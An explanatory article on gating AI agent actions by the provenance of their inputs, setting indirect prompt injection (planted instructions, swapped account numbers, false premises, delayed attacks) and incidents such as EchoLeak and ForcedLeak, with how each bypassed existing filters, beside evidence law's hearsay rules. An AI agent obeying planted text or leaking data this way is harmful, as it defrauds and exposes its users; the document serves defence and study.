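# Gating AI agent actions by where their information came from: evidence law, information-flow control and prompt injection

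## What is a provenance gate, and which attacks is it meant to stop?

A provenance gate is a check that allows, blocks or holds an AI agent's action according to where the information behind that action came from. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as those that search a mailbox or make a payment. Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what it passed through. Engineers want such checks because agents read large amounts of text from strangers (emails, web pages, files, the output of other programs), and a stranger can plant text that steers what the agent does next.

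Security researchers call that attack indirect prompt injection. The attacker never types anything into the agent, but plants text in material it will read so that it acts against its user's intention. In direct prompt injection, the hostile text arrives in the prompt itself, and in a supply-chain version it sits in the model's training data or in a reference database. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys 37 papers on prompt injection attacks from before late October 2025. In 30 of them, the attacker mainly wanted the system to do or conclude the wrong thing, while only four were about stealing data.

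Courts have long dealt with a similar problem. A judge has to decide which statements a ruling may rest on, often without knowing whether they are true, and the rules of evidence base that choice partly on who made a statement and how it reached the courtroom. The comparison is mostly useful for explaining provenance gates. Some published systems use individual ideas from evidence law, but nobody seems to have published a gate based on that law as a whole.

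### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop, which Wang and colleagues divide into six steps, two of them optional. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request go into the model's context, which is all the text the model works from. The model may look up reference documents, and it may write out some reasoning. It then produces a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and values for its arguments, such as a recipient and an amount for a payment tool. Ordinary software outside the model runs the call and adds the result to the context as text. The model produces its next call from everything accumulated so far, and the loop repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of another call.

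An agent's tool results can contain text written by strangers. A tool that reads email, for example, returns whatever the sender wrote. Such material is generally called untrusted input, meaning content that someone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered. Wang and colleagues class the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and reference databases and training data as somewhere in between. But all of it ends up in a single context, which the model processes as one sequence, and the separators that developers put between the parts are just more text in that sequence.

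This matters because language models are meant to follow instructions in text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably judge how much weight an instruction deserves based on where it came from. Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers largely know how to prevent SQL injection because a database can receive commands and data through separate channels, which a language model cannot do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this argument in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which describes popular remedies, such as training a model to prioritize instructions over data, as attempts to add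 a distinction between the two to a technology that does not have one. In remarks that appear in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, the agency said it was very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers can SQL injection.

Gavish (2026), of Google's security staff, takes a similar view of the company's own products in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writing that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem one solves and moves on from. Models may be harder to fool than they were, but a designer who needs a guarantee has to look for it outside the model.

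### One invoice, and what an attacker can change in it

Suppose a user tells an assistant to pay the invoice that a supplier emailed this morning. The assistant opens the email and finds an invoice for $840, the supplier's account number, and a request for a second payment to a different account. The user has never seen that request. The assistant needs the email that contains the attack, because the supplier's account number is nowhere else.

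Someone who controls part of that email could try to change which tool the agent calls, as the planted line does. If the model follows that line, the agent makes a payment call that the user's request never implied. This is instruction injection, the form of prompt injection in which the agent follows planted text as a command.

Alternatively, the attacker could leave the sequence of calls alone and change the value of an argument. Suppose the email has no extra line, but the account number on the invoice is the attacker's. The agent makes the single $840 payment the user asked for, but the money goes to the attacker. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) use their own invoice example to distinguish attacks on control flow (which tools run, and in what order) from attacks on data flow (which values reach a sensitive tool). They point out that a data-flow attack needs no malicious instruction.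 A filter that looks for commands would therefore miss it. In a related attack, data injection, the agent mistakes planted text for trusted data such as a sender's name.

An attacker can also target what the agent believes. Suppose the user told the agent to pay only if the supplier's trade licence is current, and a public web page falsely says that it is. The page contains no command and no account number. The agent reads it, reasonably concludes that the licence is current, and pays. An attack that relies on an openly published false factual claim, with no instructions, can be called a premise attack. It is much harder to describe as an intrusion.

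All of these attacks are harder to stop when they are spread over time. In Girrens and Wang's version, the user asks the agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details, and on Tuesday asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The planted material enters on Monday and does its damage on Tuesday, when it looks like something the agent already knew. Their threat model also includes hostile tools. A tool's name and description are part of the text in the context, and can bias which tool the model picks before it has read any email.

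### Where the gate sits, and what it checks

An action gate is a check outside the model that allows, blocks or holds a proposed tool call before the software executes it. Holding a call usually means that a person has to review it first. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the point between proposal and execution the commitment point. A check is useful there because, whatever the model has read or concluded, the call has not yet done anything irreversible, such as transferring money.

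A gate at that point can base its decision on several kinds of information, and much of the disagreement over defences is about which kind to use.

One approach uses a classifier to read the email or the tool call and estimate whether somebody is attempting an injection. But the wording may not reveal the attack. Yan and colleagues observe that the same instruction is legitimate when it comes from the user and malicious when it comes from a tool output. "Pay $2,000 to this account" could be either, and a classifier given only that sentence has no information about where it came from.

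Another approach checks the agent's proposed action and ignores the text. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly favors this approach, arguing that attackers can keep finding new ways to disguise an instruction, whereas checking a payment against a dollar limit has a definite answer. Its example is a purchasing agent whose gate rejects invoices that exceed $50,000 or come from vendors outside an approved registry, and requires human sign-off above $10,000. If the agent proposes to approve an invoice for $1.2 million, the gate rejects it, whether the proposal resulted from an injection or a plain mistake. The article argues that the gate must be ordinary deterministic code, because a second language model acting as judge would have the same weakness as the first. It adds that the agent must propose its actions as structured tool calls, since a gate cannot check a limit in free prose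 without another model to interpret it.

It would be odd to run a payment agent without these checks, but their limits have to be loose enough for real work. A planted request to pay $2,000 to a vendor already in the registry passes every check in that example, because the gate has no information about why the agent is making the payment.

A provenance gate uses that information to check whether the source of a given part of the action has the authority to decide it. Authority is a source's right to determine an action or one of its arguments. It differs from influence, which is the causal effect a piece of text had on an action, whether or not it had authority. The invoice email should influence the payment by supplying the amount, but it should not decide that there will be a second payment.

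Yan and colleagues separate trusted information, which comes from the user and the deployment (the request, the policy and the tool interface), from untrusted information, which is everything the agent reads while acting. Anything the agent writes after reading untrusted text is also untrusted, since a summary of an email is no more trustworthy than the email. An action is "admissible" when the trusted information permits the operation and its target; the remaining values may come from either source. In their example, the user names the account, the invoice gives the amount, and a line in the invoice tries to redirect the money. The rule blocks the redirection because the trusted information does not permit the new target. PROVISO trains a controller on the outcomes of past decisions rather than enforcing this as a written rule, and it labels each piece of text with its origin so that the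 controller can distinguish identical sentences from the user and from a tool.

The rule also catches the second payment in the $840 example. The first payment is harder to handle, and most of the hard design problems in this field are versions of the same problem. The user named the supplier but not the account number, which appears only in the email, so the target of a legitimate payment also rests on untrusted input. A gate that applies the rule strictly blocks both payments and leaves the bill unpaid, but an exception for account numbers in invoices would let through an attacker who swapped the account number. The missing authority has to come from somewhere else, perhaps a vendor register or a question to the user.

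Large vendors have adopted at least the principle. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, tells them to prevent untrusted context "from independently authorizing consequential actions". In its invoice example, which involves no attacker, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the work can continue. The vendor and the amount are both permitted, but nobody gave the agent the task of signing a new contract. OpenAI's test is whether the action belongs to the task. This is a question of authority, which neither a spending limit nor a malicious-text detector would settle. The guide also warns against relying on any single layer of defense. It recommends enforced limits close to the system they protect, and treats a reviewing model's output as advice that should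 never be the only barrier to an effect that must not occur automatically.

### The confused deputy, the lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

"Confused deputy" is an old computer security term for a program that misuses its powers on somebody else's behalf. The attacker gets the deputy to use permissions that the attacker lacks. Whoever planted the line in the invoice email has no access to the user's bank account, but the assistant does. The NCSC suggests that prompt injection is better understood in this way than as a form of code injection, and calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy". Understanding it this way shifts effort away from cleaning the text and towards limiting what the deputy can do once it is confused.

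Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for spotting dangerous deputies. If an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, an attacker can use the untrusted content to make it fetch the private data and send it out. Vendors have mostly responded to reported cases by closing the outward channel. This helps their own customers, but Willison notes that it does little for people who connect tools from different sources and assemble the combination without noticing.

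Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. The third is broader than Willison's, since "change state" covers a payment, while his trifecta concerns data theft. An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously and requires human approval or "another reliable means of validation". In Meta's example, an email assistant could comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, by having no access to real data, or by sending only mail that goes to trusted recipients or that a person has checked.

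The invoice assistant breaks the Rule of Two as soon as it opens the mailbox. A person then has to approve the payment, whether or not the mailbox contains a planted line, because Meta's rule applies to the whole session based on its capabilities. A provenance gate is meant to assess each action separately, and could in principle be the other means of validation that Meta allows in place of human approval. One of Meta's own examples, an internal coding agent, already uses a provenance check, but applies it to the data the agent reads, which is filtered by author lineage, instead of to the actions it takes. Meta acknowledges that users may approve warnings without reading them, and that the rule does not address lesser harms such as misinformation in the agent's answer. A premise attack that leads only to bad advice is therefore outside the rule's scope.

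### EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the account of the researchers at Aim Security who discovered the flaw. An outsider sent one email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved that email together with internal material. The employee's software then automatically made a web request that sent confidential data outside the company, without the employee clicking on anything.

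Three of Microsoft's protections failed in turn. A classifier for injected text let the email through because it read like a normal request to its human recipient. A filter on outgoing links missed the type of link used in the attack. A browser policy allowed requests only to approved domains, but the data went out through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and the disclosure followed on June 11. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no customer who had been attacked through the flaw.

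Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system. It worked on a widely used product, but only researchers are known to have used it, and Willison lists fourteen earlier demonstrations against production systems, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025. EchoLeak looks unusual in combining an attacker with no access, a victim who does nothing wrong, and a company's internal files as the target.

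ForcedLeak followed in September 2025. Researchers at Noma Security found it in Agentforce, the agent platform of the business software company Salesforce. Companies use Salesforce to put contact forms on their websites, and anyone can fill one in. An attacker could hide a request in the form's description field, and the text stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process the new enquiry. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the agent then carried out both requests and could send sensitive customer data to a domain that was still on Salesforce's allowlist. The domain had expired, and the researchers bought it for about $5. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives a severity score of 9.4 and reports that Salesforce responded by enforcing its list of trusted addresses and securing the domain again.

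Both products already had something like an action gate, a list of approved destinations. The check worked as designed and let the data through because the destination was on the list. But the list could not represent that text from an outsider had determined the destination and caused the agent to collect the data. This is the strongest practical argument for tracking provenance, and Reddy and Gujral propose provenance-based access control as one of their remedies.

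A provenance gate that watches only tool calls would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the data leaked when the chat window loaded an image in Copilot's answer. The designer has to count displaying an answer as an action too. Monitoring can also miss a leak by watching the wrong place. ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The outgoing request came from the provider's own servers, so a company monitoring its staff's computers might have recorded nothing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that ShadowLeak succeeded every time in the researchers' repeated tests.

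### How common is planted text?

These incidents were demonstrations, so they don't show how often people plant such text in earnest. Two studies from 2026 looked for it on the public web.

The more detailed study is *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. They then used a partly manual process to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

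Many of these injections are website owners' attempts to resist scrapers, and most are not attacks in the usual sense. In the Common Crawl data, the site's own operator had placed about 81% of the injections, and visitors' comments accounted for under 2%. The largest group in the full collection, 8,894 injections, is meant to disrupt whatever AI system reads the page, usually by making it produce garbage. Another 4,093 are meant to protect personal data or copyrighted text from reuse, 3,096 to expose visitors that are bots, and 1,521 to improve somebody's reputation, for instance by asking for positive reviews only. Thirteen are meant to extract data, and payment fraud does not appear as a category. About 87% of the injections are where a human visitor would not see them, in page headers, in code comments, or in text the same colour as its background.

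Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work by asking 13 models to summarize 100 of the pages in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs (1.6%). In six runs, the model correctly pointed out the injection but still complied. With pages stripped to plain text, the rate was 3.9% overall and 8% for the small models. With the raw server response, it was 0.2%, but a quarter of those runs ended in errors because the input was too long, so the low figure partly reflects runs that produced nothing usable. The plain-text result matters for provenance because stripping a page removes the markup that shows where text was hidden, which is some of the evidence that the text did not belong.

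Google published a similar search in April 2026, which used pattern matching, then classification by its Gemini model, then human review. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, notes meant to help AI summaries, attempts to keep agents away, and a small number of malicious cases that looked more like experiments than working attacks. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but from a small base, and Google gave no absolute count.

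These findings are somewhat reassuring for an agent that mostly reads public web pages. But both studies began with known phrases, so they would miss unusual wording, and Khodayari and colleagues describe their prevalence figures as lower bounds. They also report that 99% of injections try to override the model's task directly, which is roughly what one would expect from a search for phrases that override tasks. Such a search would miss an invoice with the wrong account number or a false claim about a supplier's licence, because neither contains such a phrase. An attacker targeting a particular company also has little reason to post the attempt on a public page, and neither study could look inside mailboxes or customer databases, which is where EchoLeak and ForcedLeak got in.

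### AgentDojo and its two measures

Real attacks are rare and mostly hidden, so researchers test defences in simulation. The usual test is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has four mock environments: an office workspace, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each has user tasks, injection tasks and working tools that change its state, such as an inbox or an account balance. In the bank, one user task is to pay a bill that the user identifies only by its file name, and one injection task is to send as much money as possible to the attacker. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, so the bank's 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks make 144 cases. At launch, the four environments together had 97 user tasks and 629 cases. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic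 Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations.

In each case the planted text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, in the body of an email or the contents of a file. Afterwards a short program checks the state of the environment to see whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

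The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker succeeds. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with a defence in place. AgentDojo measures utility both without any attack and under attack, where a case counts only if the agent finishes the user's task with no harmful side effects. Neither number means much alone, since a gate that refuses every payment has an attack success rate of zero on attempts to steal money but also blocks every legitimate payment. A low attack success rate can also result from a model's incompetence. In the original 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Those scores are now out of date, but a small model reported as "secure" may still owe its low attack success rate to the same failures.

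When testing a defence, the choice of attack matters as much as the choice of metric. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. They also allow a stricter count, in which the defence fails a case if any attack in a collection succeeds. Many published figures still come from a fixed set of attacks, so they are little help in predicting how a gate would perform against an attacker who has studied it.

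AgentDojo is still widely used; *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, ran 13 models from six providers on it. Wang and colleagues make the most serious complaint about benchmarks of this type, arguing that they concentrate on tasks the user's prompt specifies completely. Real agents often have to take direction from what they find, such as a configuration file, conditions in a document, or a colleague's note about what to do next. A defence that ignores such material scores very well on a benchmark where none of it is useful. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that includes helpful third-party instructions and longer workflows. The complaint applies especially to provenance gates. AgentDojo's bill-payment task does force the agent to take the payee from a file, as in the invoice example, but the user has already asked for one payment,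 so the gate never has to determine whether a document may initiate an action.

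## What does evidence law ask before a statement may be relied on?

American courts divide the decision to rely on a statement between a judge and a fact-finder, usually a jury. The judge decides whether the jury may consider a piece of evidence (its admissibility), and the jury decides how much the evidence counts if admitted (its weight). The jury may therefore find admitted evidence unconvincing, and the judge may exclude a statement that is true.

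An action gate is a little like a judge, and the agent's model is a little like a jury. The comparison is imperfect because a judge controls what the jury hears, whereas an action gate usually controls only which actions the model can take in response to what it has already read.

Federal courts use the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975 and the Supreme Court has amended many times since. The official text as of December 1, 2024 is in the House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025). To see how the rules fit together, suppose the supplier from the invoice example sues a customer for an unpaid $840, and the customer replies that the goods arrived broken.

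### The judge decides what the jury may hear

Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides any preliminary question about whether evidence is admissible. In doing so, the judge is not bound by the evidence rules, except those on privilege, which protect certain confidential communications. The judge can therefore read a questionable letter to decide whether the jury may read it. Rule 103(d) requires the court to keep inadmissible evidence from the jury as far as practicable, so the judge who screens the letter is separate from the jurors it might mislead.

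The party offering evidence has to show that the evidence meets the requirements. The Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) that the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

Rule 104(b) sets a lower standard for evidence that matters only if some other fact is true. Suppose the customer offers an old email warning the supplier that its crates were splitting. The email helps show that the supplier knew about the problem only if someone at the supplier received it. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that someone did. According to a comment on Minnesota's version of the rule, published by the Minnesota Legislature, judges would severely limit the jury's fact-finding role if they settled such questions themselves.

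Courts sometimes misplace the line between the judge's job and the jury's. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reports that some have applied the lower standard to requirements that belong under Rule 104(a). Many also treated the requirements for expert testimony as matters of weight, which led to a 2023 amendment to the expert rule. The mistake is serious because a requirement that goes to the jury as a matter of weight no longer keeps evidence out. The committee now proposes to write the preponderance standard into Rule 104(a) and to replace the test in Rule 104(b) with a general relevance test. The U.S. Courts are taking public comments on the change until February 15, 2027.

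### Relevance and the balancing test

Rule 401 sets a low bar for relevance. Evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Rule 402 makes relevant evidence admissible by default, unless the Constitution, a statute or another rule provides otherwise.

Rule 403, the most general limit, lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh its value as proof. Because of the word "substantially", close calls favor admission. In the invented lawsuit, the customer might offer forty photographs of broken crates that the supplier shipped to other people. The photographs are somewhat relevant to whether this delivery was broken too, but they would take a lot of time and might lead jurors to punish the supplier for those other deliveries. A judge could reasonably exclude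 most of them.

Neither test turns on whether the person who made a statement is in court to answer questions about it. The hearsay rule does.

### Hearsay and the missing cross-examination

Rule 801(c) defines hearsay as a statement that the speaker does not make while testifying at the current trial or hearing, and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 802 makes hearsay inadmissible unless an exception applies. Suppose a delivery driver testifies, "The warehouse clerk told me the goods were broken." If the customer offers this to prove that the goods were broken, the clerk's statement is hearsay because the clerk did not make it while testifying.

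The same words are not hearsay if their truth doesn't matter. The customer could offer them to explain why the driver stopped to photograph the crates, which makes sense whether or not the clerk was right. The drafters' notes to the original rules, reprinted in the United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), cite a real case in which a company offered customers' letters of complaint to show why it had cancelled a car dealer's franchise. The notes also exclude from the definition words that themselves change the parties' legal rights, such as the acceptance of an offer. When evidence is admissible for only one purpose, the judge must, if a party asks, tell the jury to use it only for that purpose, though jurors may find this hard.

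The usual reason for distrusting hearsay is that nobody can question the person who made the statement. The clerk may have misperceived the goods, misremembered them, lied, or meant something different by "broken", perhaps only that the packaging had split. The drafters list perception, memory and narration as what to evaluate in a witness, and mention that others add sincerity. Testifying in court is supposed to help with all four, because the witness takes an oath, speaks in front of the jury, and faces cross-examination. A lawyer could usefully ask the clerk, but not the driver, how many boxes the clerk opened.

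The drafters emphasized cross-examination most, but they described the idea that it exposes such errors as a "belief, or perhaps hope". Excluding a statement as hearsay does not imply that it is false. Even if the clerk is right, the jury won't hear the statement from the driver unless an exception applies.

A recent amendment shows how closely the rule follows this reasoning. Until December 1, 2026, a witness's earlier statement that was inconsistent with their testimony could generally be used as evidence of what had happened only if the witness had made it under penalty of perjury in a formal proceeding or deposition. Otherwise the jury could use it only to doubt the witness. The Supreme Court of the United States (2026) removed that condition. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) had recommended the change because the speaker is in court and the other side can ask about both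 versions, which makes the dangers of hearsay "largely nonexistent".

This reasoning also limits the rule's scope. A "statement" under Rule 801(a) is something a person intends as an assertion, and the Advisory Committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Its draft Rule 707 draws instead on the rule for expert witnesses, and would require a party offering AI output without an expert to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. After mixed public comments, the committee decided in May 2026 to study the draft further. For machines, the law may therefore end up replacing cross-examination with a test of the process that produced the output.

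### Personal knowledge and chains of statements

Rule 602 allows a witness to testify about something only if there is enough evidence for a jury to find that the witness has personal knowledge of it. The witness's own testimony can supply that evidence, and experts are partly exempt. If the driver testifies that the goods were broken but never looked inside a crate, the driver lacks personal knowledge. If the driver testifies that the clerk reported broken goods, the driver has personal knowledge only of the conversation, and the hearsay rule then governs what the clerk said.

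Statements often pass through several people. Under Rule 805, hearsay within hearsay is admissible only if each part of the combined statement falls under an exception. The drafters' notes give the example of a police report that contains a bystander's account of an accident. The officer has a duty to record accurately, but the bystander has no such duty. The notes explain that even if the officer recorded the bystander's words with scrupulous accuracy, that gives no assurance that the bystander was right. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), a New York case that most courts have followed, the court held such a report inadmissible.

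The rules treat summaries similarly. Rule 1006 allows a party to use a summary of writings that are too voluminous to examine in court, but the writings must be admissible and the other side must be able to inspect them. Rule 703 is more permissive, and lets an expert base an opinion on inadmissible facts if experts in the field would reasonably rely on facts of that kind. But the party offering the opinion may disclose those facts to the jury only if their value in helping jurors evaluate the opinion substantially outweighs their prejudicial effect. This test favors exclusion, whereas Rule 403 favors admission, so it is harder to use an expert to put otherwise inadmissible statements before a jury.

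An agent's summary of an email has the same weakness as the officer's report, because it can accurately repeat the sender's claim even if no one has checked whether the claim is true.

### Why business records get in

Refusing all hearsay would exclude a great deal of good evidence, so Rules 803 and 804 list many exceptions. Most cover statements made in circumstances that make them more trustworthy than ordinary talk. For example, patients have a strong motive to describe their symptoms truthfully to a doctor, and people rarely say something that exposes them to debts or prosecution unless they believe it. The Rule 804 exceptions apply only when the speaker is unavailable. One of them, which has little to do with reliability, admits a statement against a party who wrongfully kept the speaker from testifying.

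The business records exception, Rule 803(6), is probably the most useful for thinking about software. Suppose the customer's warehouse keeps a log of every delivery, and the clerk wrote "goods broken" in it on the day the goods arrived. The log is admissible if someone with knowledge made the entry, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time, if the log was kept as part of the business's regular activity, and if making such entries was a regular practice of that activity. A custodian or another qualified witness has to show all this, or provide a certificate. The other side can still keep the log out by showing that the source or the circumstances indicate a lack of trustworthiness.

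The drafters' notes in the United States Code give several reasons why such records deserve trust. Businesses check them systematically and rely on them, regular record-keeping creates habits of precision, and employees have a duty to get them right. Public records have a similar exception, based on the assumption that officials do their duty. A licensing authority's register of licences would probably qualify.

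A court may exclude a report even if it follows a regular format. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad's trustees offered a report on a crossing accident by the train's engineer, who had since died. The Supreme Court upheld its exclusion because the report was for use in litigation rather than in running the railroad. The court below had gone further, describing the engineer's statement as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". Judge Clark objected in dissent that the same reasoning would exclude almost any grocer's account book, since most business records serve the interests of whoever keeps them. The Federal Rules of Evidence later made regular records admissible by default and let judges exclude the ones that look untrustworthy, because the drafters concluded that no formula would work for every case.

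Rule 807, the residual exception, covers reliable statements that fit none of the listed exceptions. The Supreme Court of the United States (2019) adopted its current text, which took effect that December. A judge may admit a hearsay statement if sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness support it, considering all the circumstances in which the speaker made it and any corroborating evidence. The statement must also be more probative on the point than any other evidence the party could reasonably obtain, and the other side must have notice. The older version required guarantees "equivalent" to those of the listed exceptions, but those exceptions rest on such different grounds that judges had no stable standard for comparison.

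According to the committee's note on the 2019 amendment, reprinted in *Rule 807*, admitting a statement means only that the jury may consider it, and jurors need not assume it is true. In deciding whether the clerk's statement is trustworthy enough, the judge should also ignore whether the driver who repeats it seems honest, because the jury can see the driver and judge that for itself.

### Exclude weak evidence, or admit it at a discount?

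One objection to these rules is that if hearsay is weaker than live testimony, the jury could just give it less weight. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, argued along these lines in the early nineteenth century. He thought courts should generally hear all relevant evidence unless doing so would cause too much delay, expense or vexation, and should deal with unreliable evidence by believing it less. Scholars call this approach free proof.

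Some of it became law in Massachusetts in 1898, at the urging of the evidence scholar James Bradley Thayer, and in England in 1938, but both statutes applied only to civil cases. The Model Code of Evidence, an American reform proposal of the 1940s, went further and would have admitted any hearsay statement whose speaker was unavailable.

The drafters of the federal rules kept the hearsay rule because they were not persuaded that courts should admit an absent person's statement with no particular assurance that it was credible. Abolishing the rule would also have left civil and criminal cases with different rules, since the Constitution gives criminal defendants a separate right to confront the witnesses against them. The drafters still took the case for free proof seriously. They conceded in their notes that nobody wants to exclude all hearsay, that much untested evidence is better than much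 that lawyers have tested, and that a blanket refusal would be folly when the alternative is no evidence at all. They also listed critics' complaints that the traditional system was bulky, complex and poor at separating good hearsay from bad.

Jack Weinstein, then a law professor, had proposed a compromise in 1961. Judges would weigh each statement's value against the risk of prejudice, the time it would take and the availability of better evidence, and parties would have to give notice before using hearsay. The drafters rejected this too. They thought it gave judges too much discretion, and that lawyers could not prepare for trial without knowing which evidence would be admitted. They also quoted an article on Bentham and hearsay by the legal scholar Chadbourn, who found it extraordinary for judges to exclude evidence simply because they do not believe it. Rule 807 is nevertheless a limited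 version of Weinstein's idea. It requires notice and a case-by-case assessment, but applies only to statements that the fixed exceptions do not admit.

Another argument for exclusion is that parties may withhold better evidence if hearsay is always admissible. A customer whose clerk was a poor witness, for example, might rely on the driver's second-hand account and not call the clerk. Rule 807's requirement that no better evidence be reasonably obtainable is partly a safeguard against this. A supporter of free proof can reply that the supplier could call the clerk, or point out the clerk's absence and let the jury draw its own conclusion. That reply is good when the clerk is known and available, but much weaker when the speaker is anonymous or out of reach, as the author of a planted web page usually is.

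The two sides also disagree about how well fact-finders can discount second-hand evidence. Defenders of exclusion worry that jurors will remember a vivid story and forget that it was second-hand. But in American law, Rule 1101(d) exempts sentencing, search warrants and grand-jury proceedings from most of the evidence rules. A judge's training could explain the first two exemptions, but grand jurors are ordinary citizens. The reason may be that a grand jury only decides whether a case goes ahead, and the full rules apply at the later trial. When an AI agent makes a payment, no comparable review follows, which is some reason to prefer exclusion there.

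### What a discount means in numbers

Bayes' rule gives a precise meaning to "believing it less". Write H for a claim and E for a report that the claim is true. In terms of odds, the rule is:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not }H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not }H)}$$

The odds after reading the report are the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio, the last fraction, is how much more likely this report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. This fits relevance under Rule 401, since a report has some tendency to change the probability of a fact when its ratio differs from one.

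Suppose the user wants the agent to pay only if the supplier's trade licence is current. All the numbers here are invented. Before the agent reads anything, the odds that the licence is current are even, a probability of 50%. A trade directory lists a supplier as licensed 80% of the time when the licence is current and 10% of the time when it has lapsed, because some entries are out of date. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8, so if the directory lists this supplier as licensed, the odds become 8 to 1 and the probability rises to about 89%. A forum post saying the supplier is licensed, by someone who half remembers it, is weaker evidence. If such a post would appear 60% of the time when the licence is current and 30% of the time when it has lapsed, the ratio is 2, and the post alone would raise the probability from 50% to about 67%.

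Discounting the forum post means using a ratio of 2 instead of 8. Excluding it means using a ratio of 1, which leaves the probability at 50% and throws away some information. This is Bentham's argument expressed in numbers, and it holds as long as the numbers are accurate.

Now suppose whoever wrote the page wants the payment to go through and would publish "this supplier is licensed" whether or not it was true. The statement would appear either way, so the ratio is 1 and the reader learns nothing about the licence. More detail or a more official tone would not help, because the writer can add those just as easily when the claim is false. If suppliers with lapsed licences are more likely to publish such pages than suppliers with current ones, the ratio falls below 1 and the page should count slightly against the claim.

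A reader usually doesn't know whether an adversary wrote the page. Let q be the probability that one did, and assume that it does not depend on whether the licence is current. Otherwise the page is as good as the directory. The ratio is then

$$\frac{q + 0.8(1-q)}{q + 0.1(1-q)}$$

which falls quickly as q rises:

| Chance that an adversary wrote the page | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the licence is current |
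|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 89% |
| 10% | 4.3 | 81% |
| 25% | 2.6 | 72% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

On these assumptions, the ratio cannot exceed 1/q, because its numerator is at most 1 and its denominator is at least q. With a one-in-ten chance of an adversary, even an otherwise infallible page has a ratio of at most 10.

Repetition has a similar problem. Three independent directories with a ratio of 8 each would have a combined ratio of 512, which is close to proof, but three pages that one adversary wrote still have a combined ratio of 1. A reader who mistakes those pages for independent sources will be almost certain of something for which there is no evidence.

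If everyone knows that an adversary scripted a report, free proof and exclusion lead to the same result. The ratio is then 1, which means the report has no tendency to prove anything, so it is irrelevant under Rule 401 and Bentham's fact-finder would give it no weight. The approaches differ when the fact-finder has to estimate q from the text itself, because a competent adversary writes the text so that q looks small. A rule based on who made the record, and whether they made it in the ordinary course of business, relies more on facts that the adversary would find harder to arrange. But it will also exclude reports from honest sources that lack the right credentials.

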